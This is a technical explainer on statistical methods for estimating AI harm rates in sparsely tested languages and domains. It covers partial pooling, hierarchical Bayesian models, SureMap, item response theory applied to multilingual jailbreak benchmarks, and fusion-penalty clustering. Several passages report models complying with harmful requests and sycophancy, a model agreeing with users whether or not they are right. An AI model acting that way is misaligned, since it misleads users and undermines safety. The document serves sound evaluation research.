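In 1979 Robert Fay and Roger Herriot adapted the James–Stein method to estimate incomes in American places with fewer than 1,000 people, where the census sample was too small to rely on. They pulled each place's figure toward a regression prediction rather than a common mean. Their model became a standard tool of small-area estimation, the branch of survey statistics for subgroups with small samples.

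### The same model for counts

The normal version is easy to work by hand, but it fits harm rates poorly when they are near zero. It gives all languages with 75 prompts the same sampling variance, although a rate of 1% varies much less from test to test than a rate of 10%. The usual alternative models the counts directly and puts the normal distribution on the log-odds:

unsafe responsesⱼ ~ Binomial(*n*ⱼ, *p*ⱼ)

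log(*p*ⱼ/(1 − *p*ⱼ)) = *a*ⱼ

*a*ⱼ ~ Normal(μ, σ)

Here "~" means "follows the distribution", μ is now the mean log-odds, and σ is the between-group spread in log-odds. The model is Bayesian if μ and σ also have prior distributions, which describe which values the evaluator considers plausible before seeing the results. Combining the priors with the data produces a posterior distribution for each language's rate.

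This version has no single weight *w*, but the pull works in a similar way. For fixed μ and σ, the most probable log-odds for a language satisfy

*a*ⱼ = μ + σ² × (unsafe responsesⱼ − *n*ⱼ*p*ⱼ).

The bracket is the difference between the observed number of unsafe responses and the number expected at the estimated rate. A small σ shrinks that difference and keeps the estimate close to the mean. The equation also gives a finite estimate when 0 of 75 responses are unsafe, unlike a regression on the English results alone.

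In a full analysis, software draws thousands of combinations of μ, σ and the language rates from the posterior distribution and averages over them, so the estimates account for uncertainty in the spread. The moment calculation treated the spread as known, at 2.7 points.

### Six languages barely determine the spread

Each language supplies one observation about how much harm rates vary between languages, however many prompts it has. Even if the evaluator ran a million prompts in each of the six languages and knew their true rates almost exactly, they would still be estimating the spread across the wider population of languages from six rates. With Gaikwad's 75 prompts per language, those six rates also contain sampling noise.

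If the normal model holds, the 95% interval for the spread in Gaikwad's table runs from 0 to about 9.5 percentage points. Across that interval, the weights rise from 0 to 0.90 and the estimate for English falls from 7.8% to 0.7%, so the data are compatible with anything from complete pooling to almost none. The spread can remain quite uncertain even with 36 groups. In the *Toxoplasma* study, Efron and Morris put the likely values of τ² between 0.0040 and 0.0372, so the largest plausible spread was about three times the smallest.

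Reasonable changes to the calculation move the answer a long way:

- The formula that Efron and Morris used replaces *k* − 1 with *k* − 3 when estimating 1 − *w*, which corrects a bias toward too much pooling. With six languages, *w* rises from 0.43 to 0.66 and the estimate for English falls from 4.5% to 2.7%.
- Shared prompts make the observed rates vary together. With the correlation of 0.25 from the earlier example, only three-quarters of the sampling variance contributes to differences between languages. Allowing for that in the moment calculation raises *w* to 0.57 and gives English 3.4%.
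- Without English, the other five rates vary less than chance alone would predict. The moment estimate of τ² is then negative, and the usual practice is to set it to zero, which means complete pooling at 9.3%. The seventh language's estimate becomes 9.3% too.

In the last calculation, the whole estimated spread between languages comes from English. Including English makes the other languages look more varied than they are, and pooling it with them raises its estimated rate.

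Vuorre, Kay and Bolger (2026), in *Communicating causal effect heterogeneity*, find a related problem in psychology, where researchers often estimate how much an effect varies between people without adequately accounting for the uncertainty in that estimate. A Bayesian model accounts for this uncertainty, but when the data contain so little information about the spread, the prior strongly influences the result. The next table shows how much this matters for each language's estimated rate. It uses the log-odds model, with the mean fixed at the log-odds of 7.8%, and converts each language's most probable log-odds back into a rate.

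| Spread in log-odds, σ | English (0 of 75) | Swahili (8 of 75) | Seventh language (0 of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7.4% | 7.9% | 7.7% |
| 0.5 | 3.9% | 9.5% | 7.2% |
| 1.0 | 1.9% | 10.3% | 5.9% |

A prior that favours values near 0.1 would almost erase the difference between English and Swahili. In Neuwinger and colleagues' results for Llama-3.3-70B, the English and translated harm rates differ by about 1 in log-odds, so a prior for harm rates should allow for differences of that size. The evaluator should also fit the model with at least one other reasonable prior and report any estimate that changes much.

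### HiBayES

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, has built models of this kind into a software package for AI evaluations. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates the package on three sets of results. These results measure correct answers instead of unsafe ones, but the first demonstration uses essentially the log-odds model above, with subject areas in place of languages.

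That demonstration compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers to 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. The hierarchical model estimated accuracy at 47% for coding (95% interval 44% to 49%) and 84% for reasoning (95% interval 83% to 85%). With so many results, partial pooling hardly changed the separate averages, but the hierarchical model made more difference to the overall score. A plain average over all the answers is about 78% because most of the questions were about reasoning, while the hierarchical model placed overall performance midway between the two areas. A plain average of harm rates over all prompts would likewise mostly reflect English if most of the prompts were in English.

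Luettgau and colleagues compare conventional error bars with the hierarchical model's intervals, but the comparison is no evidence that the model measures uncertainty better. They warn that the error bars are much narrower and so invite overconfidence. However, the error bars show one standard error either side of the average, which is a 68% interval, while the model's intervals are 95% intervals. An ordinary 95% interval for the coding questions would run from 44% to 50%, almost the same as the model's.

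The second demonstration added GPT-4o and split each area into two benchmarks of 257 to 3,498 questions each. The statistical model pulled each benchmark's estimate toward its area's, and each area's toward the language model's overall level. The conclusions matched those of conventional *t*-tests. GPT-4o did better on DS-1000, a coding benchmark, where its interval was 47–53% and the other language model's was 34–40%. It also did better on BoolQ, a reading test (80–83% against 75–78%).

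Luettgau and colleagues ran four language models on GAIA, a benchmark of 165 tasks for AI agents, usually with ten attempts per task, and varied the reasoning effort for two of them. The models tended to either pass a given task every time or fail it every time. An ordinary binomial model fits that pattern poorly, so they gave each task its own success rate, drawn from a beta distribution, which can put most of its weight near 0 and 1. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *HiBayES* summary, this version fitted the data better, and more reasoning effort improved performance for some of the models. Harm data with the same all-or-nothing pattern would need the same kind of model.

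An evaluator who adapts these models should not copy their priors. In the first two demonstrations, the prior for the spread between subject areas was half-normal (the positive half of a normal distribution centered at zero) with scale 0.1. It puts 95% of its probability on spreads below 0.2 and less than one in a million on spreads above 0.5. Coding and reasoning were 1.8 apart in log-odds, so the prior was badly off, and it took thousands of answers to outweigh it. With 75 prompts per language, the data would correct the prior far less, and the estimate for English would end up close to the common mean. Luettgau and colleagues recommend prior predictive checks, which simulate results from the priors alone to see whether they look reasonable. With this prior, the simulated harm rates would hardly differ between languages.

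Their rule for declaring two results equivalent is also unsafe for small samples. They treat results as different if the 95% intervals do not overlap, and as equivalent if the wider interval contains the narrower one. The Wilson intervals are 0–4.9% for English, 5.5–19.7% for Swahili and 0–43% for the seventh language, so the rule would classify English and Swahili as different from each other but the seventh language as equivalent to both. An interval may be wide enough to contain another simply because the evaluator ran too few prompts.

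### Stability with less data

The Institute's summary lists reliable evaluation with smaller datasets as a practical benefit of HiBayES. The three demonstrations give this claim limited support because the smallest benchmark had 257 questions and the GAIA data, despite having few attempts per task, included 11,650 attempts in total. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, a follow-up paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), tested the claim more directly by varying the amount of agentic data.

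The study compared hierarchical Bayesian models with simple confidence intervals and two kinds of bootstrap, which means resampling the data. An item-level bootstrap resamples individual items, while a cluster bootstrap resamples whole groups, such as a prompt with all its translations. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) also describes a hierarchical bootstrap, which resamples both the groups and the items within them and gives more cautious intervals.

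The ICML study found that methods ignoring the grouping gave biased estimates and could produce spurious differences between language models. The cluster bootstrap accounted for the grouping, but its estimates shifted substantially with the amount of data. The hierarchical models were the most stable on the agentic benchmark, where their estimates of the effect of reasoning effort were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than the cluster bootstrap's.

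Stable estimates are useful, but they can still be inaccurate. A strong prior makes estimates stable whatever the data show, and complete pooling would keep the seventh language's estimate at about 7.8% with five prompts or with none. To show that borrowing improves estimates for thinly tested languages, an evaluator would have to hide most of the results for a well-tested language, estimate its rate from the rest, and compare that estimate with the rate from the full results.

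The bootstrap has a more basic problem with the seventh language, because resampling five safe responses gives 0% every time and the interval has no width. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* proposes adding an invented group to the data, which then appears in some resamples. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) instead uses a hierarchical model, in which the prior stabilizes the estimate for a task with few questions. Both methods add information that the five responses do not contain, so the width of the seventh language's interval would depend largely on the invented data or prior the evaluator chooses.

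## Use the table's structure to fill thin cells

A one-way model treats subgroups as a list and pulls each estimate toward a single mean. Results split by language and domain form a table, which carries more information than a list because each cell shares a language with the other cells in its row and a domain with those in its column. If nobody had run contextual prompts in Tagalog, the evaluator could still learn about that cell from standard prompts in Tagalog and contextual prompts in Hindi or Swahili.

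The usual model combines the two on the log-odds scale:

log-odds of an unsafe response = overall level + language effect + domain effect + interaction.

The language effect shifts every cell in a row by the same amount, and the domain effect does the same for a column. The interaction is the remaining difference specific to one cell. Without interactions, the model is additive and describes the 252 cells formed by 18 languages and 14 domains with 31 parameters, one for the overall level, 17 for differences between languages and 13 for differences between domains. In a partial-pooling version, the language effects, domain effects and interactions each have their own spread, so the model can pool languages heavily and domains lightly.

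Among the non-English languages in Gaikwad's table, harm rates vary more by domain than by language. The rate is 4.4% on standard prompts and 19.2% on contextual ones, which is the log-odds difference of 1.64 calculated earlier. The highest and lowest language rates differ by only 0.51 in log-odds. Even with the design effect of 2 from the earlier example, the 95% interval for the domain effect is about 0.6 to 2.7.

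English needs partial pooling for a different reason. Neither English cell has any unsafe responses, so an ordinary regression can't produce a finite estimate for English, a problem called separation. *Lumen-bench* (2026), a test of language models that call software tools, left three models out of its regression because they had no harmful outcomes. With partial pooling, the safest subgroups can stay in the analysis.

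### Predicting a cell nobody has tested

Suppose no one had run the 25 contextual prompts in Tagalog. The other four languages had 9 unsafe responses to 200 standard prompts and 21 to 100 contextual ones, a difference of 1.73 in log-odds. Tagalog's standard rate, 2 of 50, has log-odds of −3.18. Adding 1.73 gives −1.45, a predicted contextual rate of 19%, or about 5 unsafe responses in 25. The actual number was 3. If the true rate were 19%, a count of 3 or fewer would occur about 27% of the time, so the result is compatible with the prediction.

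One cell is a weak test, but the same test can be run for all five languages. The table below compares three predictions for each contextual cell: the other languages' rate on all prompts, their rate on contextual prompts, and the result of the additive calculation just described.

| Language | Observed | Others, all prompts | Others, contextual prompts | Additive, no pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
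| Hindi | 20% | 9% | 19% | 17% |
| Swahili | 24% | 9% | 18% | 16% |
| Bengali | 16% | 9% | 20% | 37% |
| Yoruba | 24% | 9% | 18% | 8% |
| Tagalog | 12% | 10% | 21% | 19% |
| Average error | | 9.9 points | 5.2 points | 11.0 points |

Using the column halves the average error, although ignoring it happened to work better for Tagalog. The additive calculation does worst because it treats each language's standard result as exact. Bengali had only three more unsafe responses to standard prompts than Yoruba (4 versus 1), but the calculation predicts 37% for Bengali and 8% for Yoruba.

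Pooling the language effects fixes most of this. If their spread is 0.3 in log-odds, Bengali's standard result gets a weight of 0.25 and Yoruba's gets 0.08, and the predictions become 24% and 17%. So an additive model still needs partial pooling within its rows, especially when a row contains only a few unsafe responses.

The interaction spread determines how far the evaluator can trust such a prediction. The next table starts from a predicted rate of 21% and treats the row and column effects as known. It shows the range that should contain the cell's true rate 95% of the time and the weight the cell's own results would get if the evaluator ran a few prompts.

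| Interaction spread, log-odds | Range for the true rate | Weight on 5 prompts | Weight on 25 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 15–28% | 0.03 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 9–41% | 0.17 | 0.51 |
| 1.0 | 4–65% | 0.45 | 0.81 |

With a spread of 0.5, Tagalog's observed 12% would pull the estimate down from 21% to about 16%. The prediction for an untested cell is too vague to report as a harm rate when the spread is 1.0.

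### How large are the interactions?

We can't settle this from Gaikwad's table. The contextual coefficient has a standard error between 0.75 and 1.1 in each language, and the five coefficients vary less than expected from chance alone, so the estimated interaction spread is zero. With standard errors this large, real differences of half a unit could easily go undetected.

Larger studies have had different results. In *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested six open models in 38 languages on 33 topics. Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with a user whether or not the user is right. For each prompt, they checked whether the model assigned a higher probability to a prewritten answer that agreed with the user or to one that disagreed or refused. Sycophancy was more common in the five languages with almost no training data than in well-resourced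 ones, and the gap hardly depended on the topic, which is close to an additive pattern. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the gap was 18.2 points on neutral topics and 19.8 on safety-critical ones such as illegal activities.

In the joint exercise run by Vij and colleagues, French did better than English on one set of privacy prompts and worse on jailbreaking, so no single French effect fits both. The type of domain may explain why this differs from Shah and colleagues' results. Their topics all pose the same task, while jailbreaking and privacy differ in both subject and how the prompt attacks the model. An evaluator should therefore expect more interaction in a table that mixes attack techniques with subject areas.

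In *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024) test for interactions by fitting the table with and without them and comparing the fit. Their speech-recognition data had 4,282 audio clips from 105 speakers, split by race and gender. They found an interaction (p below 0.001) when they treated every clip as independent, but only additive effects after averaging each speaker's clips. Running the same prompt repeatedly can create a false interaction in a harm table in the same way, so the test should treat prompts rather than responses as the independent observations.

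The test has other limits. When Herlihy and colleagues simulated data from a rule based only on patients' number of diagnoses, the test still indicated an interaction between age and race. A negative result can also mean only that the cells are too small to detect an interaction.

### Letting the data set the amount of borrowing

Herlihy and colleagues developed their method for small demographic groups. In their main experiment, they drew samples of 5,000 hospital admissions of diabetes patients and split each sample into 32 groups by race, age and gender. Nearly half the groups had fewer than 25 observations, and Hispanic women over 80 had six.

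Their regression includes a coefficient for each race, age band and gender, and another for each of the 32 groups. It can also use other facts about a group, such as its average number of hospital visits. The fitted coefficients minimise

sum over groups of (estimate − direct estimate)²/sampling variance + λ × (sum of absolute coefficients).

The second term is the lasso penalty, which sets many coefficients exactly to zero. At λ = 0 the method returns the direct estimates, and at a very large λ it gives every group the same rate. In between, a group keeps its own coefficient only if the coefficient improves the fit by more than the penalty it adds. Herlihy and colleagues chose λ by cross-validation, fitting on nine-tenths of the data and testing on the remaining tenth, with each tenth held out in turn.

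Across six performance measures and 20 samples, structured regression, a James–Stein-type estimator and one-way partial pooling were all much more accurate than direct estimates, especially for groups of 25 or fewer. Structured regression tended to do best on the small groups, and one-way pooling was marginally better on the large ones. The 95% intervals from structured regression were up to 20% narrower than the direct ones and had about the right coverage. The earlier method from *Model-based metrics* (2021), which also pooled across groups, gave even narrower intervals, but they missed the true value too often.

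*SureMap* (Khodak, Mackey and colleagues, 2024) replaces the lasso with normal distributions. In a language-by-domain table, its prior would build each cell's rate from a shared level, a language effect, a domain effect and a cell-specific effect. The prior needs four spreads, one for each of these components, however many cells the table has.

SureMap chooses the spreads with Stein's unbiased risk estimate (SURE), which estimates a method's squared error without knowing the true rates. The idea is easiest to see for one subgroup pulled toward a fixed value *m*, with weight *w* on its own rate and sampling variance *v*. As in the one-way model, the expected squared error is

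*w*²*v* + (1 − *w*)²(true rate − *m*)².

The true rate is unknown, but sampling noise makes (own rate − *m*)² larger than (true rate − *m*)² by *v* on average. Subtracting that excess gives an estimate that uses only the data:

SURE = *w*²*v* + (1 − *w*)²[(own rate − *m*)² − *v*].

SureMap adds up the corresponding quantity over all cells, weighted by sample size, and finds the spreads that minimise the total. It doesn't have to set aside any of the scarce data for validation.

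Khodak and colleagues compared SureMap with direct estimates, complete pooling, a James–Stein-type estimator and structured regression. SureMap was the most accurate on the diabetes data and on a census dataset where Llama 3 70B predicted people's incomes, with the largest gains in small groups. On speech recognition, it was about as accurate as the James–Stein-type estimator, and complete pooling was the most accurate when data were extremely scarce.

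A second version also uses results from other evaluations of the same AI system. In a test on 50 US states and territories, it roughly halved the average error of direct estimates in a typical state and increased the error in only two. On 20 sets of speech recordings, it reduced the error by a factor of 2 to 3.5 in every set. A safety evaluator might use results from earlier releases of a model in this way, if the releases have similar patterns of failure.

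Most of SureMap's improvement came from the overall level and the additive effects. On the state data, where groups combined race, sex and age, adding effects for pairs of attributes made the basic version of SureMap slightly worse. This favours starting with only additive effects, although demographic groups may interact less than languages and attack types do.

SureMap is less suited to harm rates because it adds effects to the rates themselves and assumes the same variance per prompt everywhere. Outside English, contextual prompts raise the harm rate by 14.8 points. If English had a rate of 0.5% on standard prompts, adding those points would predict 15.3% on contextual prompts, and a result of 0 of 25 would occur less than 2% of the time. Adding 1.64 on the log-odds scale instead would predict 2.5%, and 0 of 25 would occur about half the time. The same table can therefore be nearly additive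 on one scale and show a strong interaction on the other.

### What later comparisons add

A regression helps most when the method can also use a subgroup's own data. *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations* (Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues, 2024) compared direct estimates, regression predictions and a weighted mix of the two. The mix pulls each subgroup's direct estimate toward its regression prediction, as Fay and Herriot's income model does. Fogliato and colleagues tested the mix on the accuracy of four small language models, using datasets with 40 to more than 200 subgroups, and repeated the sampling 1,000 times.

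On average, the mix's mean squared error was 30% lower than that of the direct estimates and 20% lower than that of the regression. Its 95% intervals were about 20% narrower than the direct ones, and on most datasets they covered the true value at least 90% of the time. On one group of text-generation tasks with large subgroups, the regression's squared error was almost 20 times the direct estimate's. The mix's was only 1.6 times the direct estimate's, because the weights greatly reduced the effect of the regression's bad prediction.

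These averages can hide what happens to an unusual subgroup. Khodak and colleagues warn that SureMap makes subgroups look more alike than they are. *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026) measured the problem in simulated drug trials where the drug did nothing for one subgroup. The direct 95% interval contained that subgroup's true effect 95% of the time. Intervals from one-way partial pooling contained it 82% to 93% of the time, depending on the prior, and those from models that handled all the patient characteristics together contained it 73% to 81% of the time.

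The same simulations show why an evaluator shouldn't simply report the worst direct estimate. For the subgroup that looked worst, direct estimates of the drug's effect had a typical error of 0.40 on the log scale, compared with 0.23 to 0.27 for pooled estimates. Similarly, the worst-looking cell in a large harm table often has both a high true rate and an estimate that chance has pushed higher.

*Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (2026) takes a different approach, using signals such as a judge's scores on unlabelled responses to help estimate how accuracy varies across a test. On a general-knowledge benchmark, its best method cut the mean squared error by a factor of 5.7 with 50 labelled answers and 5.1 with 200. This approach could supplement a language-by-domain model, but for harm rates it would need a judge whose errors the evaluator had measured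 in each language.

### When the whole row is empty

If nobody has tested a language at all, an additive model has no language effect for it. The model can only predict an average language and add the full language spread to the uncertainty. Known traits of the language might narrow the prediction:

language effect = *a* + *b* × (amount of text) + *c* × (distance from English) + *d* × (tokenizer fertility) + remainder.

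*Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a study of mathematical ability, defines all three traits. Amount of text is the logarithm of the number of pages in Common Crawl, a large archive of the web. Distance from English compares 103 features of grammar, such as word order. Fertility is the number of tokens a language model needs per word, where tokens are the pieces of text it processes. The study also lets the effects of these traits vary with a model's size and use of reasoning.

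Resource level has some predictive value. Across six models, Shah and colleagues found gaps of 11.1 to 36.4 points between well-resourced languages and those with almost no training data. They also identify fertility as a predictor. But in the middle resource group, which includes Hindi and Tamil, Gemma 3 12B was only 0.8 points worse than in well-resourced languages, and Sarvam-M, a model specialised for some of these languages, was 1.0 point better. A coefficient estimated from the other models would have been wrong for both.

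Language family is even less reliable. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) tested how well a classifier of harmful requests worked in one language after calibration in another. It found no stable pattern by family or script across three models. Results for Swahili and Yoruba, which belong to the same family, varied substantially by model. The study concluded that its six low-resource languages were too few to judge how linguistic similarity matters. Gaikwad's table also has too few languages, since fitting the equation above to six would leave only two degrees of freedom.

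### Making every prompt a column

Prompts in the same domain differ in difficulty, but a domain effect treats them as interchangeable. An evaluator who has run the same prompts on many language models can estimate each prompt's difficulty separately. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) does this with item response theory, which test designers use to separate a student's ability from the difficulty of the questions.

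They tested 61 model configurations on MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful prompts in each of 10 languages. The configurations were 16 base models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek families, each run at up to four randomness settings. Each configuration answered every prompt ten times in each language, which produced about 1.9 million responses. GPT-5.2 judged the responses.

The model is

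log-odds of a safe response = discrimination × [(robustness + language adjustment) − (prompt hardness + language difficulty + prompt–language gap)].

Each configuration has a robustness, and the language adjustment makes it safer or less safe in a particular language. Prompt hardness is how readily a prompt draws unsafe responses in English. Language difficulty applies to every prompt in a language, and the gap is an interaction between one prompt and one language. Discrimination measures how sharply a prompt separates safer configurations from less safe ones. The language terms are zero in English, the reference language.

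The data alone can't separate language difficulty from the gaps, because adding 1 to every Swahili gap and subtracting 1 from Swahili's difficulty leaves all predictions unchanged. To separate them, Zhang and colleagues give the gaps a horseshoe prior, which pulls most of them close to zero but lets a few stay large. They also choose 40 anchor prompts that behave similarly across languages and hold those prompts' gaps very near zero.

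The anchors work only if the gaps are not too one-sided. In simulations where half the prompts had gaps and every gap made the prompt less safe, 60% of the chosen anchors had gaps, worse than the 50% expected from random selection. When the simulated gaps resembled the estimated ones, 27% of the anchors had gaps. So a translation system that softened most harmful requests in a language could make the language itself look safer.

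Language and harm category together explained only 8.2% of the variation in the gaps. Most of the interaction came from particular prompts, so the estimate for a thin cell can depend heavily on which prompts are in it. One prompt about hot-wiring a car accounted for 7 of the 15 largest gaps, and its Bengali version was mistranslated as a question about how to warm a car. Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation overall, but severe mistranslations were common among the most extreme gaps. A large gap is therefore a reason to have a native speaker read the prompt before reporting a safety failure.

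The study also supports borrowing information across domains. Models that refused one type of harm usually refused the others, and a single factor dominated the results. On XSafety, a second benchmark, that factor was much less dominant and only just passed the study's threshold for using one common scale.

### Less safe in English

In 22 of the 61 configurations, the harm rate was higher in English than in any other language. These were all 16 Grok configurations, all four from DeepSeek and two of the five from Claude. Because some configurations are different settings of the same model, a fairer count is 6 of 16 base models. Grok's harm rate averaged 22.0% in English and 12.3% in Bengali, or 35.4% and 18.8% for its versions without reasoning. DeepSeek's overall rates were only about 3%, so its English rates exceeded those in other languages by much less.

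Poor comprehension doesn't explain the Grok result. Zhang and colleagues checked Grok's responses in English, Bengali, Swahili and Javanese for signs that it had not understood the prompt, and correcting for these changed each rate by less than one point. On XSafety, 22 of 53 configurations were least safe in English, but eight fewer of these were from Grok and eight more were from GPT than on the earlier prompts. Whether a model shows the reversal therefore depends partly on the prompts.

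In *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), all the models tested did worse in low-resource languages, including AfriqueQwen, which often answered harmful requests directly even in English. A language effect therefore needs its own adjustment for each model, and estimating that adjustment requires at least some results from the model in that language.

### What the held-out tests measure

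Zhang and colleagues tested their model on held-out data, first a random 20% of observations, then each language in turn, then each model family in turn. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that their model gives a randomly chosen safe response a higher predicted chance of being safe than a randomly chosen unsafe one. AUC is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

| Predictor | Random observations | Held-out language | Held-out family |
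|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration's average rate | 0.701 | 0.701 | 0.500 |
| Lookup: prompt's rate in that language | 0.894 | 0.500 | 0.863 |
| Item response model without gaps | 0.887 | 0.875 | 0.807 |
| Full item response model | 0.939 | 0.875 | 0.834 |

The gaps helped most on random observations. This is also the easiest test, because the training data usually include the same prompt in the same language from the same base model at another setting. A thin cell in a safety evaluation rarely has such close neighbours.

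The gaps made no difference for a held-out language because there was no data to estimate them. The score of 0.875 shows that robustness and prompt hardness carry over to a new language. The lookup is a weak baseline here, since it scored 0.500 because it had no rates for the missing language. An evaluator would naturally use the prompt's average rate in the other nine languages instead. The score of 0.875 would be less impressive against that predictor, which the comparison doesn't include.

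For a new model family, the lookup scored 0.863 and the full model scored 0.834. The item response model can't place a family on the robustness scale without results from it, while the lookup still has data on which prompts were difficult for other families in each language. The simple lookup could therefore work well for choosing which prompts to run first on a new model.

None of these scores shows that a predicted harm rate is right, because AUC depends only on how the prompts are ranked. Suppose a language has equal numbers of prompts with predicted harm rates of 2%, 10% and 30%, an average of 14%. If the true odds are three times the predicted odds for every prompt, the true rates are 6%, 25% and 56%, an average of 29%. The ranking and the AUC stay the same. This is a serious limitation for an untested language, because the unknown language effect multiplies every prompt's odds by the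 same factor.

Zhang and colleagues also report calibration by comparing predicted chances with observed frequencies. The two had a correlation of 0.804 and typically differed by 13.6 percentage points, which is more than the overall harm rate of most configurations. Some of that difference is noise from having only ten responses per prompt. Averaging over many prompts reduces independent errors, but not an error in the language effect, which all the prompts share.

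For held-out languages, the study reports AUC but doesn't compare predicted and actual harm rates. An evaluator filling an empty row needs that comparison for each language. For example, if a method's only data on the Grok versions without reasoning came from Bengali, it might rank the English prompts well and still estimate their English harm rate at about 19%, when it was actually 35%.

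## Let the data sort subgroups into clusters with equal coefficients

Partial pooling raised the English estimate from 0% to 4.5% because it treats all six languages as draws from one distribution. A clustered-coefficient model instead assumes that subgroups fall into a few clusters, with identical coefficients within each cluster. It pools all data within a cluster and none across clusters. The evaluator doesn't have to specify in advance the number of clusters or which languages belong together.

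*Probability-Weighted Clustered Coefficient Regression Models in Complex Survey Sampling* (Gang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) develops the version described here for sample surveys, where some areas may have only a few dozen sampled households. The method is not an established tool for AI safety evaluation, so applying it to harm rates is a proposal.

### The model and its objective

For observation *h* in subgroup *i*, the model is

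g(expected outcome) = *x*ᵢₕ · βᵢ + *z*ᵢₕ · η.

The function g is the log-odds for yes-or-no outcomes and leaves the outcome unchanged in a linear regression. The variables in *x* have coefficients βᵢ that can differ between subgroups, and the variables in *z* have coefficients η that are the same everywhere. A simple model for harm rates would be

log-odds of an unsafe response = βᵢ + η × (1 if the prompt is contextual, otherwise 0),

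so that each language has its own level but contextual prompts add the same amount in all of them. An evaluator who thinks that the contextual effect also varies can move it into *x*, and the languages then cluster on both coefficients.

With *m* subgroups there are *m* sets of coefficients, but the model assumes that they take only *K* different values. Neither *K* nor the membership of the clusters is known. The method estimates everything at once by minimising

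*m* × weighted average loss + sum over all pairs *i* < *j* of penalty(‖βᵢ − βⱼ‖, λ).

The loss measures how badly the model fits. For yes-or-no outcomes, it is minus the log-likelihood, which is small when the model gave a high probability to what happened. The second part is a fusion penalty, which grows as the subgroups' coefficients move further apart. With one coefficient per subgroup, ‖βᵢ − βⱼ‖ is the absolute difference. As in the lasso, λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty has one term for each pair of subgroups, so six languages give 15 terms and the 252 cells of an 18-by-14 table give 31,626.

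The weights correct for unequal sampling. A response that had a one-in-ten chance of entering the sample counts ten times. This would help an evaluator who tests more of the prompts that are likely to fail, if they know each prompt's chance of selection. Gaikwad sampled the prompt types in proportion to their size and drew uniformly within each, so the weights make no difference to the running example.

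The method also weights each subgroup by its share of the population, which gives the few responses from a thinly tested language too much influence. If every language has the same population of prompts, the five responses from the invented seventh language together count as much as 75 from Hindi. If that language, with no unsafe responses, joined the cluster of five non-English languages, the cluster's rate would fall from 9.3% to 7.8%. It would fall only to 9.2% if every response counted equally. For harm rates, it is safer to use weights only to correct uneven sampling of prompts within a language.

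### Why the penalty has to level off

The simplest fusion penalty, L1, is the lasso penalty applied to differences: λ × |difference|. Its slope is constant, so it pulls on a difference of 3 as hard as on a difference of 0.3. A λ large enough to merge similar languages also pulls the estimates for truly different ones together, which biases them. Ma and Huang (2015), in *A concave pairwise fusion approach to subgroup analysis*, found that the L1 penalty tended to produce either many subgroups or none, whatever the value of λ.

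Gang and colleagues use the smoothly clipped absolute deviation penalty (SCAD). For a difference *t* it equals

λ ∫₀^|*t*| min{1, (γ − *x*/λ)₊/(γ − 1)} d*x*,

where the subscript + means that negative values become zero. They set γ to 3, following earlier work. The slope is then λ for differences up to λ, falls steadily to zero between λ and 3λ, and stays at zero. Two subgroups that are more than 3λ apart cost a fixed 2λ² and feel no pull toward each other.

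The next table shows what one step of the fitting algorithm does to a difference in log-odds between two languages when λ is 0.5.

| Difference before the step | After, with L1 | After, with SCAD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| 3.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |

L1 and SCAD both remove the smallest difference, but only SCAD leaves the largest unchanged. The L1 bias accumulates over many steps and many pairs. Ma, Huang and Zhang (2016), in *Exploration of heterogeneous treatment effects via concave fusion*, simulated 200 patients, some with a treatment effect of 0 and the rest with an effect of 2. With SCAD or the similar minimax concave penalty (MCP), the 200 estimates merged into two values near 0 and 2 when λ reached about 0.6, and into one value when λ exceeded 1.0. With L1, they had already merged into one value at λ = 0.05.

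When a language's observed log-odds are minus infinity, as English's are, an L1 penalty would keep the estimate finite. SCAD's penalty becomes flat once the language is far enough from the others, so the coefficient keeps falling until the software stops. The theory behind the method assumes that coefficients stay within fixed limits, so an evaluator should set a lower limit, such as log-odds of −7, which is a harm rate of about 0.1%.

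### Fitting the model in three repeated steps

The objective is hard to minimise directly because every subgroup's coefficients appear in a penalty term with every other subgroup's. Gang and colleagues use the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM). It introduces a separate variable ζᵢⱼ for each difference, requires that ζᵢⱼ = βᵢ − βⱼ, and then repeats three steps:

1. **Update the coefficients.** With the ζᵢⱼ fixed, fit the regression with an added squared cost that keeps each βᵢ − βⱼ close to its ζᵢⱼ. A linear model has an exact solution, while a logistic model needs several rounds of Newton's method.
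2. **Threshold the differences.** With the coefficients fixed, take each difference κ = βᵢ − βⱼ + *v*ᵢⱼ, where *v*ᵢⱼ is a running correction called a multiplier. When γ is 3, the SCAD rule sets κ to zero if its size is at most λ, reduces its size by λ if it is between λ and 2λ, changes the size to 2|κ| − 3λ if it is between 2λ and 3λ, and leaves anything larger unchanged. The result is the new ζᵢⱼ.
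3. **Update the multipliers.** Add to each *v*ᵢⱼ the remaining gap between βᵢ − βⱼ and ζᵢⱼ. A gap that persists therefore has more influence in the next round.

The algorithm stops when the gaps are close to zero. Two subgroups belong to the same cluster if their ζᵢⱼ is exactly zero, so the fit determines the clusters directly.

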